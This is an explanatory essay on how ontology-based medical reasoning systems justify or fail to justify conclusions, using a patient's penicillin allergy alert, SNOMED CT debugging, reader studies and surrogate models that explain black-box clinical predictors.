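As an example, the table below expresses the allergy alert for a patient called Anna in description logic, the family of formal languages behind most medical ontologies. The sign ⊑ means that everything of the kind on its left is also of the kind on its right, ⊓ means "and", and ∃drug.Penicillin describes anything that the relation "drug" links to some penicillin. Statements 1 to 3 are general, and statements 4 to 6 are facts about this case. The conclusion to explain is AlertOrder(order1), which means that this order needs an alert.

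| | Statement | In words | Does the alert follow without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amoxicillin ⊑ Penicillin | Every amoxicillin is a penicillin | No |
| 2 | Azithromycin ⊑ Macrolide | Every azithromycin is a macrolide | Yes |
| 3 | ∃drug.Penicillin ⊓ ∃patient.∃allergicTo.Penicillin ⊑ AlertOrder | An order for a penicillin, for a patient allergic to a penicillin, needs an alert | No |
| 4 | (∃drug.Amoxicillin)(order1) | This order is for amoxicillin | No |
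| 5 | patient(order1, anna) | This order is for Anna | No |
| 6 | (∃allergicTo.Penicillin)(anna) | Anna is allergic to a penicillin | No |

Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, describe a simple way to find a justification by deleting statements one at a time. The program removes statement 1 and uses the reasoner to check whether the alert still follows from the other five. It does not, because without statement 1 amoxicillin is no longer classified as a penicillin, so the program puts the statement back. The alert still follows without statement 2, so the program leaves it out. Statements 3, 4, 5 and 6 are all necessary, so the justification is {1, 3, 4, 5, 6}.

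Suppose Anna's record has a second allergy entry, "Anna is allergic to amoxicillin" (statement 7). When the program takes out statement 6, the alert still follows, because statements 1 and 7 together imply that Anna is allergic to a penicillin. The program therefore discards statement 6 and returns {1, 3, 4, 5, 7}. If the physician finds that the amoxicillin entry is a mistake and removes it, the alert will come back with a different reason. To show the physician both reasons from the start, the system would have to compute every justification, and Baader and Suntisrivaraporn note that the number of justifications can grow exponentially.

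The deletion method uses the reasoner only to get yes-or-no answers, so it does not record how the reasoner reached the conclusion. If a conclusion has two justifications, the one on the screen may not be the one the reasoner used. Other methods track the reasoner's internal steps, but Horridge and colleagues recommend using the reasoner unmodified, since that is much easier to program and, with the right optimisations, at least as fast.

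This is a minor loss for the reader of an alert. The system is designed to output whatever follows from its statements, and a justification contains statements from which the alert follows. If it is the only justification, correcting any statement in it will stop the alert. When a second program finds a medical reason for a black-box model's output, the output may not depend on that reason, and correcting it may not change the output.

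### From a justification to a proof

The reader of a justification must work out how its statements combine. Horridge and colleagues tested justifications for more than 100 conclusions from published ontologies and found that a wide range of people could not understand about 20% of the justifications.

One difficulty is that logical statements do not always mean what they seem to. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, gives an abstract example that translates easily into medicine. "Anna is allergic only to penicillins" does not entail that Anna is allergic to a penicillin, because the statement is also true if she has no allergies. A reader who misses this may look at a list of correct statements and expect the wrong conclusion.

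A proof is the chain of inference steps that leads from the justification to the conclusion. For Anna's alert it has this shape, with the numbers from the table in brackets:

```
This order needs an alert
├── An order for a penicillin, for a patient
│   allergic to a penicillin, needs an alert (3)
├── This order is for a penicillin
│   ├── This order is for amoxicillin (4)
│   └── Every amoxicillin is a penicillin (1)
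└── This order is for a patient allergic to a penicillin
    ├── This order is for Anna (5)
    └── Anna is allergic to a penicillin (6)
```

The same proof in prose reads: "This order is for amoxicillin. Every amoxicillin is a penicillin, so this order is for a penicillin. The patient is Anna, who is allergic to a penicillin. An order for a penicillin needs an alert if the patient is allergic to a penicillin. Therefore this order needs an alert."

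The tree adds two intermediate conclusions that were not in the justification, and it keeps the drug and the patient on separate branches. A physician who doubts the allergy can go straight to the lower branch and ignore the pharmacology. Readers need no instructions to follow prose, but it presents the branches one after another, so they have to remember where one ended while following the next. That is easy with five statements but would be much harder with 140 nodes, the size of the largest proof that *Evonne* (Méndez, Alrabbaa and colleagues, 2023) mentions from a study of real ontologies.

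Neither form adds any medical knowledge. The proof assumes statement 3 without giving evidence for it, just as MYCIN could print the tetracycline rule but not the reason for it. The proof also assumes statement 6, whether that entry came from a skin test or a suspicion.

Software can write the prose version automatically, a process called verbalisation. In *Testing the Adequacy of Automated Explanations of EL Subsumptions*, Schiller, Schiller and Glimm use a template for each type of inference step. Their program moves through the tree, fills in the templates and skips premises it has just mentioned. In their main example, the conclusion is that a disease of the oesophagus is a disease of the digestive system. Two of the three statements in the justification define the diseases by their location, and the third is that the oesophagus is part of the gastrointestinal tract. One step combines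 this third statement with the definition of oesophageal disease and ends "thus an esophageal pathology is located in a part of the gastrointestinal tract."

Schiller and colleagues get the justification from an existing reasoner and then build the proof with their own inference rules, some of which they chose because they shorten the text. The proof is a valid derivation of the conclusion but, like a justification, it does not record the steps the reasoner took.

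Language models can turn a proof into smoother prose than templates can, but they can also introduce errors. In *ProofTeller*, Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues gave models verified proofs and asked them to pick out the key steps, summarise the reasoning and explain the result briefly. The models showed a recency bias, meaning they tended to give too much weight to what comes last. Borgwardt (2026) lists inconsistent output and invented content among the problems in *Explaining Description Logic Reasoning*, a talk on this line of research. Templates produce stiff prose, but once somebody has checked them, they produce the same text every time.

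### The amputated finger

Justifications have proved useful for finding mistakes in ontologies. The January 2005 release of SNOMED CT entailed that an amputation of a finger is an amputation of the hand. Any physician can see that this is wrong, but finding which of the release's 379,704 statements are responsible is much harder.

The cause was a device for representing body parts. SNOMED CT split the hand into three concepts: the entire hand, the parts of the hand, and the "hand structure", which covers the hand and any of its parts. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn reproduce the error in a simplified ontology, where its justification has four statements:

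- An amputation of the finger is an amputation whose site is a finger structure.
- An amputation of the hand is an amputation whose site is a hand structure.
- Every finger structure is a part of the hand.
- Every part of the hand is a hand structure.

The error is in the second, although all four look reasonable. "Hand structure" includes the fingers, so the definition covers the removal of any part of the hand. The false conclusion would disappear if the two amputation definitions referred to the entire finger and the entire hand instead.

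The justification does not identify which of its statements is wrong. Removing any of the four would block the false conclusion, but the last two also support a correct one, that an injury to the finger is an injury to the hand. Deleting "every finger structure is a part of the hand" would therefore remove the correct conclusion about injury along with the false one about amputation. Méndez and colleagues designed Evonne, a tool for viewing proofs, partly to help ontology builders choose what to change. It lets them compare possible repairs and see which other parts of the ontology each would affect. Sixteen experts in logic tried the tool and gave positive feedback.

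Even a single statement can contain more than the reader needs. In the simplified ontology, the last statement also includes the claim that parts of the hand are parts of the entire hand, which does not contribute to the amputation error. Horridge and colleagues call a justification "laconic" if it has no such superfluous parts.

The search for the responsible statements, known as axiom pinpointing, also has to be fast enough to use. On the full SNOMED CT release, deleting statements one at a time had not produced an answer after 24 hours. A method that discards half the statements at once, when it can, took 26 minutes. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn then had the program first collect only the 57 statements that could bear on finger amputation. It then found the only justification in about half a second. This justification contained six statements, because the real definitions are more complicated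 than the simplified ones.

They repeated the search for 27,477 other conclusions in SNOMED CT, and each search took about a second on average. The average justification had about seven statements, and the longest had 36. Roughly a third of the conclusions had more than one justification, so the problem with Anna's second allergy entry is not rare.

This is good evidence that justifications help the people who build ontologies. A builder already doubts the conclusion, knows the notation and wants to find the statement to change. A physician with a patient waiting has a different task, and the speed and size of a justification are weak evidence of whether it helps with that task.

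### Tests on readers

Schiller and colleagues tested their generated texts on seven current and former members of Ulm University, all with experience in computer science. Each read eight explanations and judged whether they were logically correct. In two of the eight, the researchers had replaced the name of one concept with an unrelated name. The participants caught these errors in every case but one. They said they could follow the reasoning, but disagreed about whether the texts should be shorter.

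The researchers planted the errors to check that participants read carefully, not to test their reasoning. An accidental error is more informative. One template left out the words "defined as", so a text stated only that a digestive system pathology is a condition located in part of the gastrointestinal tract, and then concluded that an oesophageal pathology is a digestive system pathology. The underlying proof was valid, but this conclusion does not follow from the text, just as "a penicillin is an antibiotic" does not imply that every antibiotic is a penicillin. Only one of the seven participants noticed. This is closer to an anecdote than a measurement, but it suggests that even technically trained people can accept an explanation because it reads like a sound argument.

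Researchers in Dresden and Saarbrücken have run eight studies of how people read logical explanations. Six concern proofs, and Studies V and VI concern conclusions that do not follow.

In Study I, Alrabbaa and colleagues interviewed 16 university students who had basic knowledge of logic. Each student saw four medical proofs, one of which explained why a finger amputation counted as a hand amputation. The proofs came as a long text, a short text, a long tree and a short tree, with the trees in formal notation. The students rated the short proofs easier in both formats. They ranked the short tree best of the four versions and the long text worst. Experience with logic made no difference.

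These are opinions about difficulty, and the study did not test comprehension objectively. Because of the medical content, some students also spotted the odd statement at once without using the proof, so the researchers replaced medicine with nonsense in the next studies. They ran these online with participants who mostly had no experience of logic. A typical statement was "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes."

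In Study II, which did not compare formats, 101 participants took a short test of general reasoning ability, and their scores accounted for about 30% of the variation in how well they did on logic tasks. Study III used the same test to divide 173 participants into stronger and weaker reasoners, and showed everyone both trees and texts. In the final ranking, participants preferred trees, mainly because the stronger reasoners did. But participants answered no more questions correctly with trees than with texts, and their ratings directly after each proof did not differ between the two formats.

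Alrabbaa and colleagues think the questions were too hard. The average score in Study III was 2.36 out of 12, which leaves little room for one format to produce lower scores than another. Online participants received a fixed fee, and the researchers also suspect that many of them hurried. Some passed the attention checks and still finished in under 15 minutes.

Study IV used simpler proofs, with letters instead of the nonsense words, and showed each of its 108 participants only trees or only texts. This time the reasoning test did not predict how well participants did on the proofs. The planned analysis depended on that link, so the researchers did not run it. They suggest that the six-point scale was too short and that these participants differed from the earlier ones. They still cite both Study III and Study IV as finding no advantage for either format, although only Study III compared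 them.

The later studies tested whether people who know a subject need less of the proof. Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues recruited 102 people online for Study VII of *In the Heart of the Beholder* and kept the data from 95. Each person read one proof about magical artefacts and one about science fiction. Before one of the proofs, they watched a video that taught the background to about half of that proof's steps. The proofs started collapsed, and participants clicked to open the steps they wanted to see.

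After the video, people did not open fewer steps, finish sooner, find the task easier or do better on the comprehension questions, so the study found no sign that prior knowledge helps. Borgwardt and colleagues suggest that a short video may not make anyone an expert, especially in an invented subject, and that people may click buttons because they are there. They add that some participants may have paid little attention, and that ordinary internet users may differ from people who are used to logic.

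To look into this, they gave the same task to seven people with some knowledge of logic and interviewed them afterwards (Study VIII). Some had opened the whole proof because they did not trust what the video had taught them. Others were torn between the instruction to open steps only when necessary and the need to answer questions about the proof. The interviews also showed that people could pass the comprehension test without looking at the proof, by following the wording of the questions. This undermines the test more than any of the other problems, and it helps explain why 80 of the 95 people in Study VII made no mistakes. The seven participants did tend to find the proof easier after the video, but they are too few to establish whether the video helps in general.

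The null results are weak evidence because the tests were too hard, too easy or answerable without the proof. They do not show that trees and texts work equally well or that prior knowledge is useless. They also do not support the idea that people better understand the proofs they like.

The readers in these tests were students, university staff, people with training in logic and paid internet users. None of the studies specifically recruited clinicians or patients, although both Study I and the Ulm test included medical explanations. Borgwardt concluded in July 2026 that formal explanations are "mainly useful for experts", meaning experts in logic, and named explaining description logic to laypeople as future work.

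The eight studies also didn't test a more basic question, whether a proof helps people more than the justification alone. Alrabbaa and colleagues wanted to know this, and expected a larger effect there than from any change of format. A test using Anna's alert would give some physicians the five statements and others the tree, then ask both groups whether the alert would still appear if she had a second allergy entry and somebody deleted the first.

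## Missing data and missing conclusions

If somebody deletes both of Anna's allergy entries, the alert disappears, and so does its explanation. Justifications and proofs start from a conclusion that the reasoner has drawn, so neither helps a physician who orders amoxicillin and gets no alert. That physician may still need an explanation, because the screen looks the same whether Anna has no allergy, nobody asked her, or a mapping error attached her allergy to the wrong concept.

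### When no alert appears

Prescribers can miss more errors with a faulty alert system than with none. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each case contained one clear prescribing error. With no decision support, the students missed the error in 49.1% of cases. When decision support was on but failed to warn them about the error, they missed it in 77.8%, although the researchers had told them to check every prescription against a built-in drug reference. The faulty system also raised a false alert about a safe drug in each case, which may have distracted the students, so the missing alert may not explain the whole difference.

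Allergies are sometimes missing from the records that alert software checks. Bakor and Ramírez (2026), in *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, compared the hospital and primary care records of 223 patients with medication allergies in Madrid. The allergy was only in the hospital system for 94 patients and only in the primary care system for 36. For five, it was only in free-text notes. None of those five had any recorded harm, but another patient went into anaphylactic shock, a life-threatening allergic reaction, after receiving amoxicillin. No alert had appeared because the allergy was not in the electronic record.

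Even an allergy recorded in the right place may not produce a warning. Lee, Harnik and Gore (2025), in *Documentation of Drug and Non‐Drug Allergies in Public Hospital Electronic Health Records*, surveyed UK hospital trusts. Of the 44 trusts that suggested causes for incidents involving food and other non-drug allergies, nine said one cause was that the system had not flagged allergies staff had entered.

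Suppose Anna's allergy is recorded only as a sentence in an old clinic note: "Came out in hives on penicillin." Any physician who opens the note will understand it, but the reasoner no longer has statement 6, "Anna is allergic to a penicillin". It can still derive that the order is for a penicillin, but not that Anna is allergic to one, so the rule does not apply and no alert appears.

Other software could extract the allergy from the note. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found that this was uncommon because free text was difficult to process. Language models have since made extraction much easier, but somebody still has to connect them to the alert system, and each extracted allergy has to be mapped, which could introduce errors.

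### Unknown or absent

Ontology reasoners normally treat a fact missing from Anna's record as unknown (the open-world reading), while databases normally treat it as false (the closed-world reading).

The choice makes no difference to the alert, because the rule requires a recorded allergy and Anna's record has none. It matters when a conclusion depends on something being absent. For example, a second rule might mark an order as "no allergy conflict" if the patient is not allergic to penicillin. Under the closed-world reading, Anna's order gets this mark, which is false reassurance. Under the open-world reading it does not, because the reasoner cannot derive whether she has the allergy.

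The open-world reading is safer here, but it leaves many ordinary questions unanswerable. *Enhancing Automated Decision Support across Medical and Oral Health Domains* (2014) describes an ontology-based system that could not find patients who had diabetes but no gum disease. It needed a statement for each patient that gum disease was absent, but records mostly list the diseases people have.

One solution is to interpret missing information differently for different data. *A Goal-Directed Implementation of Query Answering for Hybrid MKNF Knowledge Bases* (2011) gives the example of pharmacy data, where software can reasonably infer that a patient is not taking an unlisted drug. This works if the pharmacy's list is complete, but it would miss a drug the patient bought elsewhere.

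Borgwardt, Forkel and Kovtunova (2021), in *Temporal Minimal-World Query Answering over Sparse ABoxes*, propose a different compromise, with clinical trials in mind. A trial may exclude people with cancer, but under the open-world reading every patient might have cancer unless the record rules it out. Their method builds a minimal situation that contains only what the record and the ontology imply. Answers about what a patient has do not change, but the software checks the minimal situation to answer questions about what a patient lacks. A patient with no recorded or implied cancer therefore counts as free of it.

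The method also fills gaps between visits. A patient who has diabetes at one visit still has it at the next, because the disease is currently incurable. The software can assume that a count of a type of immune cell stayed above 250 between two measurements above that level if they were four weeks apart, but not if they were years apart. Somebody has to choose a rule for each kind of fact. The diabetes rule would work badly for drug allergies because, as Bakor and Ramírez point out, many people recorded as allergic to a drug can tolerate it.

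Treating unrecorded cancer as absent is sensible when listing trial candidates whom staff will examine before enrolling. Making the same assumption about allergies is riskier when prescribing. Anna would count as not allergic because the only evidence of her allergy is in a note.

Hospitals can reduce the guesswork by recording absence explicitly. The *US Core Implementation Guide* from HL7, which publishes the FHIR standard, has one code for "patient not asked" about allergies and another for "no known allergy". In *FHIR 30390*, a request to change a draft of the guide, a reviewer objected to using the same code for both and distinguishing them only by a separate status field, because anyone who overlooked or misread that field could harm a patient. HL7 accepted the objection with modifications.

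These codes help only if staff enter them correctly. *Categorization of adverse drug reactions in electronic health records* covers 96,708 patients in an Australian system, of whom only 44.5% had any entry in the allergy section. Among those with an entry, 175 had the status "allergy status unknown", but for 15 of them the same field also contained a documented reaction.

An explicit "no known allergies" can also be wrong. In *Margaret McNaughton*, the coroner Joanne Lees (2025) describes a patient whose admission records at an English hospital listed no known allergies, although the hospital's own web portal had listed a penicillin allergy since May 2023. A doctor prescribed an antibiotic containing a penicillin. The patient had a cardiac arrest within 25 minutes of receiving it and died eleven days later. Lees criticised the failure to check the portal, not any alert software. But software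 that relied on the admission entry would have had no basis for an alert under either reading.

### Two answers to "why not?"

Logicians have two standard ways to explain why an ontology *O* does not entail a conclusion *η*:

- Abduction finds a hypothesis *H*, a set of statements that would yield the conclusion if somebody added them to the ontology (*O* ∪ *H* ⊨ *η*).
- A counterexample is a situation in which every statement in *O* is true and *η* is false.

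For Anna's order, one hypothesis is the missing statement 6. The alert would appear if her record listed an allergy to a penicillin. The physician can check for this allergy by asking Anna or opening the old note.

Abduction also allows useless hypotheses, such as "this order needs an alert", which assumes the conclusion. The user can avoid these by restricting the terms a hypothesis may contain. Even a sensible hypothesis is not evidence of its own truth. The software would offer the same hypothesis for a patient who has taken penicillin for years without trouble, because that patient's record also lists no penicillin allergy.

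A counterexample for Anna's order is a situation in which everything in her record is true and she has no penicillin allergy. It shows that the alert does not follow from the record, but Anna may still have the allergy, because the record is also consistent with a situation in which she does. A physician who saw only a diagram of the first situation could easily mistake it for a description of Anna.

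In *Why Not?*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2023) added both kinds of explanation to Evee, a set of extensions for the ontology editor Protégé. One of its abduction tools accepts facts about individuals and could handle Anna's case. The counterexample tools ignore such facts and explain only general statements. The closest they could come to Anna's case is to explain why "every order for amoxicillin needs an alert" does not follow. The diagram would show an order linked to amoxicillin but not to an allergic patient.

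Counterexamples can reveal problems that the user was not looking for. In Alrabbaa and colleagues' main example, an incomplete ontology of pizzas does not entail that a "spicy American" is a spicy pizza. The diagram of the counterexample includes a topping that is both mozzarella and tomato, because nobody had stated that a topping cannot be both a cheese and a vegetable, and under the open-world reading the reasoner could not assume it.

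Studies V and VI, from the series on how people read logical explanations, compared the two approaches. In Study V, Borgwardt and colleagues randomly assigned 63 students from a computer science course to see counterexamples, abduction or no explanation. In one type of task, an ontology lists the ingredients of a margherita pizza, all of them vegetarian. It does not follow that the pizza is vegetarian, because the ontology contains no statement that the list is complete. After seeing an example like this, the students judged whether similar statements followed.

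The average score out of 24 was 21.17 with no explanation, 21.54 with counterexamples and 20.81 with abduction. Differences this small could easily arise by chance (*p* = .731). The researchers had planned for 158 participants, and the students without explanations already scored 88%, which left little room for improvement. The results therefore cannot show whether the explanations were useless or the tasks were too easy to need them.

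Study VI used a more realistic task. After training with the tools, eighteen regular users of Protégé repaired small ontologies so that a missing conclusion would follow, thinking aloud as they worked. Sixteen preferred abduction to no explanation, and 15 preferred counterexamples to no explanation. Ten preferred abduction to counterexamples, and six preferred the reverse.

The task may have favoured abduction because Evee lets users add a hypothesis to the ontology with a click, whereas users given a counterexample have to work out the repair themselves. A physician could similarly make Anna's alert appear by adding "Anna is allergic to a penicillin" to her record, but would first need to find out whether it is true.

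### The CKG Clinical Explanation Engine

Software can also report gaps in the evidence without a user asking "why not?" *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes the CKG (clinical knowledge graph) Clinical Explanation Engine, which explains the output of an earlier program, CKG Reasoner. That program compares a patient's findings with descriptions of dengue, malaria and influenza. *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (Das, 2026) reports that the reasoner encodes medical knowledge directly and does not learn from patients' known diagnoses.

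The engine keeps three properties of each finding separate. Availability is whether the record contains any measurement of it. Coverage is the share of its expected parts that the record contains. Fever, for example, can have an onset, a duration and a temperature, so a record with only the last two has a coverage of 2/3. Activation is how closely the finding matches the description of a particular disease, from 0 to 1. If *q* lists how well each of *d* parts matches, activation is

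√((*c*² + *ρ*²) / 2), where *c* = Σ*q* / (|*q*|√*d*) and *ρ* = |*q*| / √*d*

and it is 0 if nothing matches. If a record contains all three parts of the fever, and two match fully and one not at all, *c* and *ρ* are both √(2/3) and activation is about 0.82. Coverage is 1, because nothing is missing.

The table shows how the engine handled the evidence for dengue in one patient.

| Evidence | State | Consequence |
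|---|---|---|
| Concentrated blood | Measured, activation 1.000 | Counts as an important matching sign |
| Mildly low platelet count | Measured, activation about 0.953 | Counts as an important matching sign |
| Low white cell count | Measured, activation 0 | Does not match, but does not count as missing |
| Other important signs | Measured, partial coverage | The report notes the gap, which does not justify a test |
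| Dengue antigen and PCR tests | Not measured | The engine may recommend a test if its policy lists one |

Fixed rules then determine the recommendations. The engine recommends a confirmatory test only if a result is missing altogether, the result is critical for the disease, and a written policy lists a matching test. It recommends urgent review if a measured warning sign has an activation of at least 0.50. If there is no such sign and overall coverage for the disease is below 0.80, it recommends supportive care and review by a clinician. The two clinicians among the authors reviewed and corrected these policies.

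To test whether the distinctions matter, Das and colleagues produced 90 traces, one for each of the three diseases in each of 30 patients. They then ran the engine again with partial or inactive evidence relabelled as missing, keeping the disease scores and the policy the same. The recommended actions changed in 20 traces. In ten dengue traces, the engine no longer counted partially recorded blood concentration as a warning sign, so it recommended fluids by mouth and rest instead of urgent review. In the other ten, it recommended dengue or influenza tests for which the record already held partial evidence.

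A milder change, which removed only the label "partial", altered all 90 reports but none of the recommendations. Comparing the wording of reports would therefore be a poor way to find changes that matter to patients. The experiment does not show that the ten lost urgent reviews were medically necessary. The engine checked every patient against all three diseases, so a dengue trace may come from a patient without dengue, and nobody compared the recommendations with patients' outcomes.

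Das and colleagues also planted five kinds of fault in each trace, such as a false statement about the patient, a rule that did not exist or an action missing from the policy. A checking program detected all 450 faults and accepted all 90 unaltered traces. It looked for known kinds of fault, one at a time. For sources, it checked only that the cited file existed, so a file that did not support the claim would have passed.

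A larger audit covered 11,289 patients and about 1.7 million rows of evidence. The availability and coverage labels were consistent in 99.29% of rows. In the other 12,117 rows, one part of the exported data marked evidence as observed while another marked it as missing. The engine was designed to prevent this confusion. It takes its availability label from the part that marked the evidence as observed, so the conflict alone could not trigger a test, but other software using the data might misread it.

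These checks show that the values, rules, sources and recommendations mostly agree with one another, but not that the medical content is right or that a clinician would understand a report. The study did not test clinicians' decisions. On one dengue dataset, CKG Reasoner classified only 55.8% of patients correctly, and the engine does not correct its results.

Despite the title of their paper, Das and colleagues describe the traces as "partial execution records, not exhaustive formal proofs". Some steps keep at most eight findings, and one leaves out a condition that the program tested. The traces record which rules led to a recommendation, but they cover less of the diagnosis. CKG Reasoner makes its final classification by sorting a group of patients into two clusters, so one patient's result can depend on the others. None of the engine's six types of step describes this clustering.

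The engine also depends on correct availability labels. If a record wrongly indicates that a patient has had a dengue test, the engine may not recommend one the patient needs. Das and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out this risk would require checking the original records.

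## Using an ontology to explain a black-box model

The allergy alert would stop if somebody deleted from its ontology the statement that amoxicillin is a penicillin. Other developers start with a black-box model that makes its predictions without an ontology, then add one to explain those predictions in medical terms. Deleting a statement from this ontology might change the explanation but not the prediction. Because a separate program writes the explanations, the main question is whether they are faithful to the model, and somebody has to test this.

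The separate program is often a surrogate model, which is a simple, readable model trained to imitate the black-box model. *Concept Tree* (2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which the black-box model classifies the cases and a decision tree supplies the explanations. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, such as whether the patient is over 60, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Fidelity is the rate at which the surrogate gives the same outputs as the model it imitates. A surrogate that copies every output of an inaccurate model, including the mistakes, has perfect fidelity but low accuracy, because accuracy is the rate at which outputs are correct.

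### Doctor XAI

Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020) built Doctor XAI, a program to explain a neural network called Doctor AI, which uses the diagnosis codes from a patient's past hospital visits to predict the diagnoses at the next one. Doctor XAI runs the network on many patient histories and records the predictions, without using the network's internal workings. The codes come from ICD-9, which Panigutti and colleagues call an ontology. ICD-9 is a classification, but Doctor XAI needs only a hierarchy with narrower codes under broader ones.

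The program starts by finding patients similar to the one whose prediction it has to explain. A simple comparison treats any two different codes as equally far apart, so a patient with a broken wrist is no closer to one with a broken hand than to one with food poisoning. Doctor XAI instead uses Wu-Palmer similarity, which for two codes *c*₁ and *c*₂ is

WuP(*c*₁, *c*₂) = 2*d*(*L*, *R*) / (*d*(*c*₁, *L*) + *d*(*c*₂, *L*) + 2*d*(*L*, *R*))

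*L* is the lowest ancestor that the two codes share, *R* is the root of the hierarchy, and *d* is the number of steps between two points. If the shared ancestor is two steps below the root and one step above each code, the similarity is 4 / (1 + 1 + 4) = 4/6, or about 0.67.

Swapping one code for the other counts as 1 minus their similarity, here 0.33, while adding or removing a code counts as 1. The distance between two visits is the lowest total for turning one list of codes into the other. Another algorithm then aligns two patients' visits, even if one patient had more visits, and calculates an overall distance.

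These distances partly reflect the design of the ICD-9 hierarchy. If the shared ancestor were only one step below the root, the similarity would fall to 2/4, or 0.5, even though each code would still be one step from that ancestor.

Once it has the similar patients, the program alters their histories. It picks a code at random from a history and removes every code with the same prefix. Panigutti and colleagues give this example, in which the program picked 276.4:

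| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 276.1, 276.2 | 276.4, 530.1 | 507, 530 | 276.2, 530.19 |
| After | none | 530.1 | 507, 530 | 530.19 |

The prefix 276 covers disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance. The history has seven different codes, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to keep or remove them, many of which differ only in which variant of a condition is missing. Grouping the codes by prefix leaves three groups, which can be kept or removed in 2³ = 8 ways, but the altered histories then cannot show which of the three 276 codes influenced the network.

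The program alters the histories of the similar patients rather than that of the patient in question because versions of a single patient might all get the same prediction, and a decision tree can't learn anything from identical predictions. It then runs Doctor AI on the altered histories and fits the tree to the predictions. An ordinary decision tree can't take a sequence of visits as input, so the program first turns each code into a single number. It adds 0.5 if the code occurred at the last visit, 0.25 if it occurred at the visit before that, 0.125 for the one before that, and so on.

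The explanation is the path through the tree that fits the patient. In the published example, a patient with four visits has a value of 0.25 for code 584.5 (acute kidney failure), which means the code occurred at the second-to-last visit. One condition of the rule requires a value above 0.12, so the code must have occurred at least once in the last three visits. The full rule for the predicted diagnoses combines several such conditions.

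### How well the trees matched the network

Panigutti and colleagues tested three versions of the method on 1,000 patients from MIMIC-III. They measured fidelity with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tree misses diagnoses that the network predicts or adds others. The versions without ontology-based alteration changed each code independently at random.

| Use of the ontology | 10 similar patients | 30 | 50 |
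|---|---|---|---|
| To choose patients and alter histories | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| To choose patients only | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| None | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

The full method had the highest fidelity in every column, but with 50 similar patients it beat the version without an ontology by only 0.01. With 10 similar patients, choosing them through the ontology did not help by itself (0.73 against 0.77), so the benefit seems to come from how the program altered the histories.

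Part of that benefit may come from an easier test. The researchers tested each tree on held-out altered patients, generated the same way as its training patients. Removing whole groups of codes produces fewer kinds of altered patient than changing every code independently, so the full method's trees were probably tested on less varied patients. A fairer comparison would test all three kinds of tree on the same patients.

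They also checked whether the tree agreed with the network about the patient in question. This score, called "hit", is the share of 272 diagnosis groups on which the two agree. The network predicted only ten groups per patient, so a tree that predicted none would score about 0.96. That makes the scores of the trees trained on altered histories, all at least 0.98, less impressive than they look. Some trees trained only on real patients scored 0.93 with an average fidelity of 0.12. The full method's average rounded to 1.00, which means the tree and the network disagreed on at most about one group per patient on average.

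Even a perfect match would only have explained what Doctor AI predicted, and it predicted poorly on this dataset. Its top ten predictions included 35.0% of the diagnoses that patients went on to receive, while listing a patient's most frequent earlier diagnoses captured 38.3%. Panigutti and colleagues say that good predictions were not their goal, which is reasonable for a test of fidelity, but a doctor would still want to know that a simpler method did better.

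The 2020 paper names doctors as the target users but does not report any test with readers. Panigutti's (2022) doctoral thesis, *eXplainable AI for trustworthy healthcare applications*, adds a study of healthcare professionals.

### Trepan Reloaded

Doctor XAI explains one prediction at a time. Trepan, an algorithm from the 1990s, builds a single decision tree to imitate an entire neural network. *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2021) introduces Trepan Reloaded, a version that favours general concepts on the theory that readers find them more familiar.

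At each step, Trepan looks for the feature that best separates the network's different outputs. It measures this by information gain (IG), the amount by which knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the output. Trepan Reloaded multiplies the gain by a factor that depends on how general the feature is:

IG′(*X*) = (1 − IC(*X*)) × IG(*X*), where IC(*X*) = 1 − log *n* / log *N*

*N* is the number of concepts in the ontology, and *n* is the number at or below *X* in the hierarchy. In the paper's bank loan example, *N* is 13. "Loan applicant" is a specific concept with an *n* of 2, so IC is 1 − log 2 / log 13, or about 0.73, and the feature keeps only 27% of its information gain. "Entity", with an *n* of 12, keeps nearly all of it.

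A feature that is missing from the ontology gets a gain of zero, however much it matters to the network. The full loan ontology had no concept for credit history or education, so both were excluded from the tree before the program examined the network. A reader would conclude that the network ignores credit history, whether or not it does. Gender was a more general concept than being married or self-employed, and it came first in the small loan tree, so a reader would also conclude that the network starts with the applicant's gender.

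### The reader study

Confalonieri and colleagues tested the trees on 63 volunteers, who were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Thirty-four saw trees about loans, and 29 saw trees about heart disease. The study did not specifically recruit clinicians or patients. Twenty-eight of the volunteers had a PhD, and 47 had some familiarity with decision trees.

The volunteers did not know which trees used an ontology. In the classification task, they used a tree to decide the outcome for a person described to them. In the inspection task, they judged whether a statement about the tree was true, for example that a man's education affects whether he can get a loan. In the "empowerment" task, they said whether a person could do anything to change the outcome. The table gives averages for ordinary Trepan first and Trepan Reloaded second.

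| Task | Correct answers | Time in seconds | Confidence (1–5) | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 87%, 94% | 43.3, 24.3 | 4.38, 4.56 | 4.06, 4.50 |
| Inspection | 78%, 90% | 28.4, 21.3 | 4.10, 4.36 | 3.83, 4.20 |
| Empowerment | 49%, 67% | 117.5, 57.8 | not asked | not asked |

In a fourth task, volunteers compared pairs of trees and tended to find the Trepan Reloaded trees easier to understand, at least among the small and medium trees.

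This is better evidence than most work on ontologies and explanation because it measured what readers could work out as well as what they liked. Maddalena, Baião and colleagues, in *Sobre a Interação entre Inteligência Artificial Explicável (XAI) e Ontologias*, reviewed 31 articles and concluded that ontologies tend to enrich explanations, but that evidence about users' understanding is still limited.

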